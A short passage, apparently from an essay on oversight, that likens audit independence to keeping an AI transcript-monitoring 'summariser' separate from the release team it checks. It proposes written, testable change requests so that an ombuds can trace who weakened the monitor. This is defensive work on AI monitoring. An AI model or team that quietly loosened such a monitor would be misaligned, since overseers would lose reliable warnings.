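Bodkin and colleagues have similar safeguards for their audits. Auditors don't review work they contributed to or supervised, new people regularly take over, and a failed audit has no effect on anyone's performance review. The last rule may matter most, since people will hide problems if admitting them damages their careers.

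This separation has drawbacks. A small company may not have enough people for three independent groups, and outside reviewers may not know enough to recognise a subtle fault. The release team will also sometimes be right that a summariser is raising too many false alarms, so it needs a way to ask for changes.

Zulauf recommended that managers give clear written instructions instead of passing on orders by word of mouth, and the same practice would help here. If a release team had to ask for changes to the summariser in writing, with reasons, the monitoring team could test the old and new instructions on the same transcripts before deciding, and an ombuds could later see who had asked for what.
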